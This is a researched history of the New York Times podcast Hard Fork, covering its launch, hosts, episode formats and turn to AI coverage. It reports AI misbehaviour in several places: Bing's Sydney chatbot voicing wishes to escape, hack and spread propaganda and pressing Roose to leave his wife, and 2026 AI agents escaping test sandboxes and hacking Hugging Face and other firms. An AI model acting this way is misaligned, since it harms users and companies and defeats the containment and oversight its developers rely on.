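# History of Hard Fork, the New York Times podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton

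## The pitch and the launch, 2021 to 2022

Hard Fork is a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who runs the independent newsletter Platformer, launched it in October 2022 and hosted it until September 2026. That month, NPR (2026), the American public radio network, announced the pair's new show, Machine Gods, which covers artificial intelligence (AI) twice a week. Max Read has been Hard Fork's guest host since October 2026. The New York Times describes him as a writer who has worked on technology and the internet for more than a decade.

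AI was the show's main subject for most of the Roose and Newton years, but the two men had first pitched a show about cryptocurrency, and the name dates from that time. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and extend one block at a time. When two computers add different blocks at the same moment, the chain forks. According to a lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course, this happens all the time and the networks seem to keep running. A hard fork, which is more lasting, is a change to a blockchain's rules that splits it into two incompatible versions. Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin this way in 2017.

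### The two hosts

Roose first worked for the Times in 2011, writing about Wall Street banks for DealBook, its financial news section. He left for New York magazine, then joined a media start-up that failed, and returned to the Times as a technology columnist. His column, The Shift, covered changes in technology, business and culture, according to the web page for the show's trailer, *What’s a Hard Fork?* (The New York Times, 2022). By 2022 he had published three books. The latest was *Futureproof*, which offers nine rules for humans in an age of automation.

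Roose writes in *Leaving The Times*, a June 2026 essay, that he became interested in audio around 2018. He guest-hosted an episode of The Daily, the paper's news podcast, about a right-wing news outlet on Facebook, and heard more praise for it than for any print story he had written. In 2020 he hosted Rabbit Hole, an eight-part series about how people come to hold extreme views online. He interviewed PewDiePie, one of YouTube's biggest stars, and the last two episodes followed believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory. Roose enjoyed making the series, though he found the subject depressing. It briefly reached first place in the podcast charts.

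Newton covered technology for The Verge, a Vox Media news site, from 2013 to 2020. In 2017 he started a newsletter there, The Interface, about the conflicts between technology platforms and democracy, and wrote more than 570 issues. He spent much of 2019 reporting on the contract workers who remove violent and abusive posts from Facebook, many of whom suffered lasting psychological harm. One of Facebook's largest contractors then left the content moderation business, and Facebook agreed to pay its moderators $52 million.

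Newton left his job to found Platformer, which began publishing on 5 October 2020. Subscribers paid $10 a month for four issues a week. In his opening post, Newton argued that a publication might cover technology companies more clearly if it did not depend on them for traffic or advertising, and said he hoped to add a podcast and live events. He kept Platformer when Hard Fork began, so the show had one host on the Times's staff and one who owned a business.

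Roose had the idea of pairing up with Newton. After Rabbit Hole, he listened to every podcast in the iTunes top 100 and tried to work out why each one succeeded. Most of those he liked were loose, unscripted conversations, and the best had several hosts with real chemistry. Newton was a friend with a background in improvised comedy and a record of scoops, and he disagreed with Roose just often enough to keep a conversation interesting.

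Roose and Newton later made a more journalistic case for the format on Longform, a podcast on which writers discuss their work. Roose said print pieces feel permanent and definitive, whereas on a podcast he can admit he does not know what to make of something and return to it a month later. Newton had come to think people like listening to conversations they do not quite follow, an idea he expected many editors to scoff at. They were already hosting Hard Fork by then, so their remarks are better evidence of what they learned from making the show than of why they proposed it.

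### From "Not Gonna Make It" to Hard Fork

Roose and Newton pitched the podcast in 2021. In his farewell column, *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) recalls that Silicon Valley was then in the grip of "crypto mania", and that they assumed the podcast would follow the effort to rebuild the internet on the blockchain. Roose remembers a somewhat wider plan, in which three hosts would sit at a round table and discuss Web 3.0 (the promoters' name for that rebuilt internet), meme stocks (shares that small investors bid up together after talking about them online) and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds that people can enter through a headset). The planned title was "Not Gonna Make It", after a taunt that crypto enthusiasts on Twitter used against people who did not understand or buy crypto. Roose does not name the third host.

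The Times said no. Roose now calls the idea half-baked and the refusal wise.

The departure of Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist and one of the best-known interviewers in the field, reopened the matter. She had joined the Times as an opinion contributor in 2018, according to TheWrap's *Kara Swisher to Leave The New York Times*. Her podcast there, Sway, started on 21 September 2020. Its subject was who has power and who lacks it, according to WNYC's *Kara Swisher Investigates Power* (2020). Twice a week she interviewed leaders from politics, culture and technology, and the paper promoted the programme in its Opinion section, according to RAIN News' *Kara Swisher leaving The New York Times*.

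On 7 June 2022 Bloomberg's *Kara Swisher Leaves the New York Times to Return to Vox Media* (2022) broke the news. Swisher said that she had become interested in owning intellectual property and in sharing the rewards of building a business with a partner. Two months later, in Axios' *Kara Swisher steps away from hosting Code Conference* (2022), she said more bluntly that she wanted to do what she liked without "a large committee to do it". When Roose and Newton left in 2026, they also said they wanted to own what they made. A newsletter writer at Poynter, the journalism institute, reported with regret that Swisher's show Sway would end.

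Roose says Swisher left "shortly after" the Times turned him down. If Newton has the year of the pitch right, either the paper took months to decide or Swisher left later than Roose suggests. Both men agree that the Times passed over their crypto show and later took them on for a general technology show. Roose credits the change to the vacancy Swisher left, and Newton thanks Sam Dolnick, a senior editor at the paper, for approving the programme.

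Someone else was already using the name "Not Gonna Make It", so the hosts used their second choice, Hard Fork, which Roose has called another "regrettably dated crypto term". They recorded a few pilots, each, in Roose's view, "slightly less bad than the last".

The trailer came out on 27 September 2022, but the Times has since replaced it with a newer recording under the same date. In the current version of The New York Times' *What's a Hard Fork?* (2022), the hosts use ChatGPT to invent a cocktail and mention that the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried has gone to jail, neither of which was possible in September 2022. The newer trailer preserves Newton's summary of the format, in which an esteemed Times columnist is "constantly interrupted by his gay friend".

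### The Sway feed

A podcast feed is a file at a fixed web address that a listener's app checks at intervals, downloading any new episodes. Because people subscribe to the address, a publisher can end one show, start another at the same address, and reach everyone who subscribed to the first. The Times did this with Sway, so people who had subscribed for Swisher's interviews instead received Hard Fork, in which Roose and Newton joked about the metaverse.

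In 2026, years after the handover, some podcast directories still had "sway" in the web address of their Hard Fork page. One directory's copy of the episode list from The New York Times has 357 entries, 197 of them older than the Hard Fork trailer. That is close to the number a twice-weekly show would have produced between September 2020 and the summer of 2022.

Starting with Kara Swisher's subscribers was a large advantage for a new programme, since most podcasts begin with none. Some of them were angry. Roose summarises the first listener reviews on iTunes as variations on "who put these idiots in my Kara Swisher feed", followed by a request for help removing them. He wrote this comic paraphrase almost four years later, and he gives no figure for how many of Swisher's subscribers stayed or left.

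The Times also promoted the show in its other podcast feeds. On the day of the first episode, it sent Rabbit Hole's old subscribers a one-minute notice, *Kevin Has a New Podcast* (2022). Four days later, it ran the full 66-minute episode in the feed of The Ezra Klein Show, an interview podcast by one of its opinion columnists.

### The first seven episodes

In its announcement, which Editor & Publisher ran as *Introducing 'Hard Fork,' a new podcast from The New York Times*, the Times named three subjects: whether the metaverse would ever exist or was only a marketing ploy, what was going on with AI-generated art, and what would replace social media if its era was over. The hosts added that the technology industry was turning into "something new and strange" and that listeners might come away with some reasons for hope. Cryptocurrency, the core of the pitch a year earlier, now appeared only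 in the podcast's title. Newton says this was because crypto was already in decline by the autumn of 2022.

Seven episodes came out before the end of November, one each Friday with a break on the 25th:

| Date (2022) | Title | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Elon’s Hidden Motives + A Meetup in the Metaverse | Musk's bid for Twitter; the metaverse |
| 14 October | Legs Are Coming + $36 Burritos + Shocking AI News | Meta and virtual reality; gig work; AI |
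| 21 October | Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It? | AI image generators |
| 28 October | Emergency Pod: Elon Musk Owns Twitter | Musk's purchase of Twitter |
| 4 November | Life Under Musk: Two Twitter Employees Speak Out | Twitter from the inside |
| 11 November | A Verified Mess: Turmoil from Twitter to FTX | Twitter; FTX; layoffs at Meta |
| 18 November | A Hard Fork in the Road: FTX’s Unraveling and Elon’s Loyalty Oath | FTX; Twitter |

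The hosts soon covered the announced subjects. In the first episode, Roose looked for friends in the metaverse and talked to Kashmir Hill, a Times reporter who had written about life there. A week later, the hosts discussed Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's hope that virtual reality would rescue his company. By the end of the month, Podcast Business Journal (2022) had run a notice summing up the show's range as "From the Metaverse to Generative A.I."

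The episode of 21 October matters most for what came later, because the hosts devoted it to AI nearly six weeks before ChatGPT was released to the public. Their guest was Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, which had just raised $101 million. The company was behind Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions and that anyone could download and run. In the notes to *Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?* (2022), the Times quotes him calling it "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression", provided a few large companies did not control it. The hosts also brought on "A.I. Kevin" and "A.I. Casey", which were presumably computer imitations of themselves, since the credits thank a man from Play.ht, a company that makes synthetic voices.

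The same notes link to a press release in which Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, urged federal agencies to address "unsafe" AI practices. This touches on AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. Newton has written that he and Roose questioned AI executives about safety "from the beginning". The Mostaque episode partly supports this, but the questions in the notes are about who should control image generators and how people might misuse them, a narrower topic than AI systems behaving in ways nobody planned.

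Twitter soon dominated the show, and five of the first seven episode titles name Musk or the company. Musk had agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion, tried to get out of the deal, and revived it just before the show began. In the first episode, Newton doubted that he meant it. Musk had completed the purchase by the time of *Emergency Pod*, which came out on the usual Friday with the Times reporter Kate Conger as guest. For *Life Under Musk*, the hosts spoke to two Twitter employees about a week of fear and confusion in which managers asked engineers to print out their code. The podcast's announcement had raised the end of social media as a general question, but within a month the hosts were reporting on Twitter's troubles every week. This suited Newton, who had covered social media companies for years and was breaking one story after another about Twitter.

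The hosts returned to cryptocurrency when FTX, the exchange that Bankman-Fried had founded, collapsed in the second week of November. *A Verified Mess* (2022) covered the collapse alongside Musk's warnings to his staff about Twitter's finances. By the following Friday, billions of dollars of customers' money were at risk, and the Times's notes to *A Hard Fork in the Road* (2022) mention a company balance sheet with an apology written into it. Newton says he still fears that Bankman-Fried would have come on as a guest and charmed both hosts if the show had started slightly earlier, which the Times's refusal in 2021 may have prevented.

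On Wednesday 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. It ran on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Hard Fork was not quite eight weeks old. The title of that Friday's episode led with a quarrel between Musk and Apple and did not mention ChatGPT. The next episode, on 9 December, was titled "Can ChatGPT Make This Podcast?"

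## The Bing chatbot conversation of February 2023 and the turn to AI

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Hard Fork covered the launch that Friday. The guests were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, according to the episode notes in The New York Times' *Explore every episode of Hard Fork*. Roose wrote in the Times that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine, but he changed his mind within a week, after a two-hour conversation with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February.

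### Two hours with Sydney

Only a small group of testers could use the chat feature at that point. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a mild start to the conversation. When Roose asked the chatbot for its internal code name, it replied that this was confidential. When he asked whether the name was Sydney, which journalists had already reported, it asked how he knew. It said that it had no complaints about its rules and that, if it could have one new ability, it would like to see images, perhaps of the Northern Lights.

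Roose then brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide and repress. The chatbot answered that it might not have one because it was "just a chat mode". Roose asked it to imagine what such a self would wish for, and to be as unfiltered as possible. It first reminded him that this was "not the real me", then gave a long list of wishes, including to break its rules, escape the chatbox and be alive.

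With more prompting, the chatbot added hacking computers and spreading propaganda. One answer described engineering a deadly virus and persuading an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. As soon as that answer was complete, a generic error message replaced it, apparently because of Microsoft's safety filter. Roose pointed out that the chatbot could write about such acts but not carry them out.

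After about an hour, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. It kept returning to its love for him for most of the second hour. Roose replied that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner with his wife. The chatbot answered that the dinner had been boring and that the couple did not love each other. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave sensible advice with links, then went back to declaring its love.

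A large language model writes a reply by predicting which words are likely to follow all the text so far, including its own earlier replies, so an hour of talk about secret desires makes more such talk likely. Roose offered this as one possible explanation. He also suggested that the model might be drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. He wrote that Sydney was not sentient and that he had deliberately pushed it to its limits. Scott, whom he interviewed the next day, did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but thought the length and range of the chat might have contributed.

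Roose still had trouble sleeping. Until then he had thought the biggest problem with these models was their factual errors. Now he worried that they would learn to influence people, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways", and might one day be capable of dangerous acts of their own.

### The coverage and Microsoft's response

The Times published his column and the full transcript on Thursday 16 February. Hard Fork followed on Friday with *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm* (2023), in which the hosts discussed why the chatbot seemed both more powerful and more unsettling than they had first thought. Roose also appeared twice that week on the Times podcast The Daily. In *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast*, he told listeners that "something is not right" and that he doubted Microsoft had meant to build this into a search engine. On Sunday, The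 Daily ran the whole Hard Fork episode as a *Sunday Special* (2023), which brought the four-month-old podcast to The Daily's audience.

Microsoft's first response came from Scott, who called the conversation "part of the learning process" and said the company might try limiting the length of chats. In *The new Bing & Edge*, the company soon announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one answer. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and that users needed to clear the context between sessions. Only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 messages or more. According to the newsletter item *Bing Unbound*, the cap arrived a week and a half into the public demonstration, and Microsoft soon raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day.

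Microsoft did not mention Roose in its notice, and other testers had alarming sessions too, so his column was probably only part of the reason. Hard Fork still jokingly took the credit, calling its next episode, on 24 February, "Kevin Killed Sydney".

### Did it bring AI safety into the mainstream?

Newton wrote in 2026 that the conversation "captivated the world and brought AI safety discussions into the mainstream". There is good evidence that it captivated many people. Two days after the column appeared, Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that the conversation was perhaps the most prominent example of the new Bing's weirdness. Roose retold the story on a podcast from The Ringer (2023), whose host said he was convinced AI would be one of the most important stories of the decade. The novelist Mary Gaitskill wrote in UnHerd that she had not understood why anyone would want to read a conversation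 with a chatbot until she came across this one.

The part about AI safety is harder to support. Reports of Bing's behaviour had been circulating for most of a week before Roose's column. A timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat*, by the programmer Simon Willison, begins with the launch and lists articles by the technology reporter Benj Edwards on 10 and 14 February, then Willison's own post on the 15th. Willison (2023) reports in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that his post, a collection of the strangest examples, had drawn more than a million visitors by the 24th and got him onto live television news.

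Before Roose's column came out, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, had also encountered Sydney and concluded that the focus on factual errors was "missing the point". In a hostile session, the chatbot compared Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. An NPR report, which WHYY carried as *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, mentioned Roose as one of several examples.

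The transcript also left many people wondering whether Sydney was sentient, as Next Big Idea Club recalled when introducing an interview with Roose the following month. Hard Fork spent part of its 24 February episode on the same subject. The hosts discussed the risk of an AI catastrophe more directly in late May, when they interviewed a researcher about how AI could lead to a doomsday scenario, and again on 2 June, after a group of AI experts had signed a letter warning of a "risk of extinction". By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable model, and Altman had testified before Congress, so the public had plenty of other reasons to think about safety.

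Newton's claim is therefore too strong, but it is partly right. Roose gave a very large general audience a memorable example of an AI system behaving in a way its makers had not intended and could not explain. Several people did so that week, and Roose probably had the most readers.

Newton concedes that the column drew "a fair amount of ridicule". Some came from television, and the notes to a March 2023 episode of the podcast Probably Science (2023) mention "backhanded compliments" to Roose from the comedian John Oliver. McGregor (2023) raised a more sober objection in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, published on the blog of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The post proposed reading the chat log as improvised theatre. The transcript fits this reading quite well. Roose set the scene and asked for unfiltered answers, and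 when the chatbot obliged, he praised it for being honest and vulnerable with him.

Newton thinks the mockery was an early case of commentators twisting themselves "into pretzels" to deny that anything important was happening with language models. That may be a fair description of the jokes, but it does not answer the point about improvisation. Still, a search engine that tells a married user to leave his wife has a fault worth reporting, regardless of who steered the conversation there.

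### The turn to AI

Both hosts say they chose to focus on AI and that their audience grew as they did, but they remember the choice a little differently. Roose writes that the podcast was already gaining listeners from its Twitter coverage when ChatGPT came out. He had written a book on AI and had sources in the industry. "We decided to focus pretty much exclusively on AI," he writes, and more and more people then wrote in to say they loved the show. They included people who ran Silicon Valley companies, botanists in Scotland, schoolteachers in Oregon, 11-year-olds who listened with their parents, and 80-year-olds who wanted to be able to discuss technology with their grandchildren. As far as he could tell, they had little in common except that they were interested in AI, afraid of it, or wanted something light-hearted for the Friday commute.

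Newton says that using ChatGPT was enough to make him and Roose take language models seriously, and that after the Bing conversation Hard Fork "went after the AI moment harder than any other story". He adds that they made room for other subjects. "The more we talked about AI, the more people listened," he writes. Neither host gives audience figures to support this.

The episode list shows that Hard Fork turned to AI on 10 February 2023. Only one of the five episodes between 6 January and 3 February opened with an AI story, an interview with a high school English teacher who had brought ChatGPT into her classroom. From 10 February to 7 April, AI was the lead story in the regular Friday episode nine weeks in a row. The first of these episodes covered the launch of the new Bing and came out four days before Roose's long conversation with the chatbot, which suggests that the competition between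 Microsoft and Google would have drawn the show towards AI even if Sydney had said nothing unusual.

During those weeks the hosts talked to a congressman who was studying AI, covered the release of GPT-4 and asked listeners to send voice memos about how they used AI. People replied that they used it to negotiate their rent and understand medical results.

A count of AI-led episodes shows how much of the change lasted. An episode counts as AI-led if the first story in its title or description is mainly about AI systems or the companies that make them. The count includes extra episodes but not repeats of other podcasts. The titles come from four podcast directories: Chartable for 2022, the list already cited for 2023, The New York Times' *Hard Fork* for 2024, and a transcription site's page, *Hard Fork*, for 2026.

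| Period | Episodes | Led by AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| October to December 2023 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| October to December 2024 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| January to March 2026 | 15 | 11 | 73% |

The upheaval at OpenAI that November accounts for part of the 2023 figure, since three of the nine were extra episodes about it. The list for that quarter has no episodes for two Fridays in holiday weeks. If the hosts published on both and led with something else each time, the share would still be 56%. The last row covers a different season from the others, and a few of its cases are debatable, such as an episode that opened with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, buying his AI company, xAI.

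The figure for 2024 is low because the hosts led that autumn with the American presidential election, Donald Trump's plans for technology, cryptocurrency in Congress and the threatened ban on TikTok. They still covered AI, but lower in the running order. Nine of the twelve titles name an AI subject somewhere in them, from a teenager's suicide to doctors competing with ChatGPT. Newton's description of a show organised around AI, with room for other stories, fits the record better than Roose's "pretty much exclusively", at least until 2026.

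The hosts also reported on AI by trying it out. They visited Google's robotics laboratory in July 2023. For an episode in May 2024, Roose spent a month building relationships with 18 AI companions, and Newton interviewed one of them on air.

### Interviews with the AI companies

As the show concentrated on AI, the heads of the leading companies became regular guests. By June 2026 Roose counted two interviews with Altman, two with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and three with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He seems to have left out one of Altman's appearances, since Altman was a guest twice in 2023 and joined the hosts on stage in 2025. The main interviews up to the middle of 2025, with dates from The New York Times and, for the last two, from The New York Times, were these:

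| Published | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | Sam Altman, with Kevin Scott of Microsoft | The new Bing |
| 31 March 2023 | Sundar Pichai, Google | Google's chatbot, Bard, and competition with ChatGPT |
| 21 July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Why it is hard to build AI safely |
| 21 November 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The future of AI (recorded on 15 November) |
| 23 February 2024 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Google's new models; existential risk |
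| 28 February 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Surviving the A.I. Endgame" |
| 23 May 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "Living in an A.I. Future" |

Altman's second interview became news for a reason nobody in the studio seems to have foreseen. Newton writes in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that he ran into Altman a few days before OpenAI's developer conference, and that Altman suggested a conversation about the long-term future of AI. They recorded it on Wednesday 15 November 2023. The hosts asked about copyright, open-source development (releasing models for anyone to use and modify), and how to build AI responsibly and avoid the worst outcomes.

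Roose and Newton did not use the interview that week. The episode of Friday 17 November was about a wearable AI pin and a Thanksgiving meal of lab-grown meat. OpenAI's board fired Altman the same day. On Saturday, Roose and Newton released a 21-minute emergency episode discussing what they knew and the many things they did not. By Monday afternoon, more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back.

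Newton wrote that Monday that he and Roose had just posted the interview, though the episode list dates it to Tuesday the 21st. The notes describe Altman as OpenAI's "former chief executive", but he got his job back on Tuesday night, and the hosts recorded another emergency episode. The Daily then repeated the interview, presenting it as a guide to how Altman had become a controversial figure inside his own company.

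The recording was valuable to listeners because Altman had set out his views without knowing he was about to be dismissed as chief executive. It also showed how little access can reveal, since Newton had sat across from him two days before the dismissal and was as stunned by it as anyone. The hosts returned to the subject several times. In April 2025 they ran a segment on solving the mystery of OpenAI's "blip", and a year later they interviewed the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about their investigation of Altman.

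Critics of the industry and researchers who study its dangers also appeared on the show. In January 2023 the hosts talked to Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist who was suing the makers of AI image generators. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed doomsday scenarios that May. In November Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how her agency was approaching AI regulation. The president of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was a guest in August 2026.

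### Criticism and disclosures

The most common complaint about the AI coverage was that the hosts were too credulous. In July 2025 they played voice messages from some of their critics, including Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine. The researcher Max Long writes in *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork* that the critics objected to a drift towards boosterism and to the hosts' confidence that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) was close and would be good for humanity.

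Long agreed with them. He had learned a lot from the show at first, including from the interviews with Hassabis and Amodei, but came to think it resembled "AI corporate marketing". He granted that the hosts mocked the worst AI-generated junk and challenged the most outrageous company claims, but objected that they did not take the intellectual, ethical and environmental risks seriously. By his account, they used the July segment to explain why they still thought their approach was right, and most of the critics' points did not come up again.

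Newton replied that the hosts had questioned AI executives about safety all along. Roose ended his farewell essay with advice from Floyd Norris, a former Times columnist, who told him that reporters earn respect by being accurate and by being fair even to those they criticise, rather than by cheerleading.

The episode list does not support the harshest version of the charge. The hosts devoted segments to AI's environmental impact, to whether a chatbot could share the blame for a teenager's suicide, and to the case for regulation in California. In April 2025 they followed an episode on "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress, with one on whether AI was a "normal" technology.

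However, titles don't show how hard the questions were, and company leaders tended to get more airtime. Pichai and Hassabis each had an episode to themselves, while Cotra shared hers with the surgeon general's warning about social media and a game in which the hosts drew headlines from a hat. Roose was also close to some of the people he covered, and had spent several weeks at Anthropic's headquarters for an article before the first Amodei interview.

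Other objections concerned conflicts of interest. In the last week of 2023, the Times, which employed Roose and owned the podcast, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Both were among the companies that Roose and Newton covered most. The hosts opened the episode of 5 January 2024 with the lawsuit, discussing the claims and what was at stake for publishers.

Newton acquired a conflict of interest of his own a year later, in January 2025, when his boyfriend started work as a software engineer at Anthropic. Newton writes in Platformer's *Ethics policy* that his partner found the job independently, does not pass him confidential information and will not be a source for his reporting. They live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. Newton emails the disclosure to every new subscriber. In February 2026, according to the Wikipedia article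 *Casey Newton*, he told Hard Fork's listeners that the two were engaged and that his fiancé worked for Anthropic.

Listeners who knew of both connections could allow for bias, but its direction was not obvious. The lawsuit gave the show's owner a reason to be hard on OpenAI, while Newton's household depended partly on a salary from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic was also featuring more in the show. Amodei's second interview came out the month after Newton's partner started there, and Mike Krieger, another Anthropic executive, was a guest in May 2025. In January 2026, Amanda Askell explained the new constitution for Claude, the company's chatbot. Between 20 February and 1 March 2026, the hosts led two episodes with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

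## One episode taken apart, and the people who made the show

By the summer of 2026, Hard Fork episodes had a settled order, which the 7 August episode follows closely. CNAS's *The White House’s Secret AI Rules + the State of Model Alignment* (2026), a notice from the Washington think tank where that week's guest is a fellow, gives the episode's title. The title lists three items joined by plus signs: a news story about unpublished AI rules, an interview about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the last appearance of a comic segment called Hot Mess Express. Roose had written in June about leaving the Times, so regular listeners knew that the hosts would soon be gone.

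### Before the theme music

Hard Fork's episodes start with a cold open, a short exchange between the hosts before the theme song. Newton credits this format to Davis Land, the founding producer, who also thought listeners should always hear someone laughing before the song. Dan Powell wrote the song, and Newton says more than a handful of listeners have told him they will miss it.

A cold open doesn't have to relate to the week's news. In Hard Fork (2024), a transcript from 31 May, the hosts discuss how couples announce a relationship online. Roose, who hasn't dated in a long time, remembers changing his status on Facebook. Newton thinks that would make him look old. Roose suggests LinkedIn, and Newton imagines a post about ten lessons his new relationship has taught him about enterprise software. In Hard Fork's *DeepSeek DeepDive + Hands-On With Operator + Hot Mess Express!*, from January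 2025, the hosts joke about an encouraging message from ChatGPT that predicts a phenomenal taping, and one of them doubts that it would write this if it had ever heard the show.

These exchanges are short. The one in Hard Fork's *The Pentagon vs. Anthropic + An A.I. Agent Slandered Me* (2026) takes up about a minute and a half of a 64-minute episode. After the music, the hosts introduce themselves, Roose as a Times technology columnist and Newton as being from Platformer, and name the show. They then preview the episode's three parts, which is useful because the parts may have little in common.

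### Secret rules and rogue agents

The first part usually covers the biggest story of the week. On 7 August it was the White House's framework for evaluating what the most advanced AI models can do. According to *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House announced the framework but decided not to release it to the public. The word "secret" in the episode's title therefore fits the framework's contents, though not its existence. People outside the government could respond to the announcement but had no published text to check it against.

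The timing made this more awkward, because in July AI agents that OpenAI was running internally had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Hiscott and colleagues report that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had also been communicating and working together before the attack. Members of Congress were demanding urgent action to find out what had happened.

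The second part covered these incidents, after another report had described new ones. The guest was Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them. The hosts asked him how to get the models under control. They had a personal reason to be careful with the subject, since the Times had sued OpenAI and Newton's fiancé worked at Anthropic.

Many of the incidents that summer began as tests. To measure how good an agent is at hacking, a developer tells it to break into practice systems that are sealed off from the outside world. The test becomes dangerous when the agent gets out and attacks a real company. The summary of *Sovereign Agents*, another publication on CNAS's site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that disclosed escapes of this kind during the summer. One firm's carelessness is a weak explanation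 when four companies were involved, so an independent evaluator was a sensible person to ask.

Painter testified on 30 September at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI. His written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), covers the attack on Hugging Face, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate the next incidents. He told the senators that, as interest and concern grew, policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". When Ajeya Cotra came on Hard Fork in May 2023 to discuss how AI could lead to disaster, she talked mostly about things that had not happened yet, but three years later the hosts could ask Painter about real break-ins.

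### Hot Mess Express and HatGPT

After discussing rogue agents, the hosts turned to lighter material. In Hot Mess Express, an imaginary train brings in embarrassing stories from the technology industry, and the hosts decide how bad a mess each one is. Examples from the reading list that The New York Times published with the episode of 20 February 2026 include an Australian Uber driver who charged $5 to turn on the air conditioning in a heatwave, a Meta patent for an AI that would let people keep posting after they died, and an activist investor who thought that Japan's largest toilet maker was an undervalued AI stock.

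In HatGPT, the other main recurring segment, the hosts draw headlines from a hat and discuss each one until somebody has had enough and says "stop generating", a reference to the button that used to interrupt ChatGPT mid-answer. They were playing it by May 2023. In Hard Fork's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT* (2025), the stories included the American education secretary's unusual pronunciation of "AI". A year later, they included an AI agent that published angry blog posts about Wikipedia banning it from writing articles. The hosts played the final HatGPT on 28 August 2026, three weeks after the last Hot Mess Express, in an episode that The New York Times lists under Meta's $17.1 billion settlement.

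Both segments let Roose and Newton get through several small stories that could not fill a third of an hour each. They also had some lesser segments for the same slot:

- **One Good Thing:** each host brings a piece of good news about technology. On 13 February 2026 the choices were a new way to make Spotify playlists and progress towards decoding whale sounds.
- **The Hard Fork Review of Slop:** the hosts look at AI-generated junk. On 6 March 2026 a Times journalist joined them to discuss the AI videos that YouTube shows to young children.
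- **System Update:** this closed the episode of 22 May 2026, after a visit to Google's annual developer conference and an interview with Sundar Pichai.
- **Tool Time:** this closed the episode of 10 July 2026, after a discussion of social media bans and another of AI consciousness, according to The New York Times.

### The usual hour

The 7 August episode was typical in structure. Between 6 February and 5 June 2026, Roose and Newton made 16 regular Friday episodes, not counting an emergency episode and two repeats of other podcasts. According to The New York Times's list, 15 of the 16 have three items in the title. The episodes ran from 55 to 74 minutes. In at least 11, the guest came second, between the news and the closing segment, and half of the 16 ended with HatGPT, Hot Mess Express, One Good Thing or the Review of Slop. Kara Swisher, whose subscribers the show had inherited, was a guest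 on 17 April.

The hosts usually followed this order but broke it when they had a reason. On 27 February the economist Anton Korinek joined them for the opening story, about AI and the job market, and they spent the rest of the hour on updates to three earlier stories. Interviews accounted for some of the variation in length. The April 2025 episode with the education secretary's slip ran for 80 minutes.

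### Emergencies, holidays and predictions

Because Hard Fork comes out weekly, the hosts made emergency episodes for news that broke just after a release. These were usually about a single subject and much shorter than normal, like the one they made when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. In January 2025 they made one about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable AI model had alarmed American investors. DeepSeek also led the next regular episode, and Roose said on the show that they rarely spent two episodes in a row on the same company. By then they had booked a specialist, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, to explain the race to build powerful AI.

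The show's coverage of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance went out of date even faster. In the regular episode of Friday 27 February 2026, the hosts discussed an ultimatum due to expire at 5:01 that afternoon. The same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". A few hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

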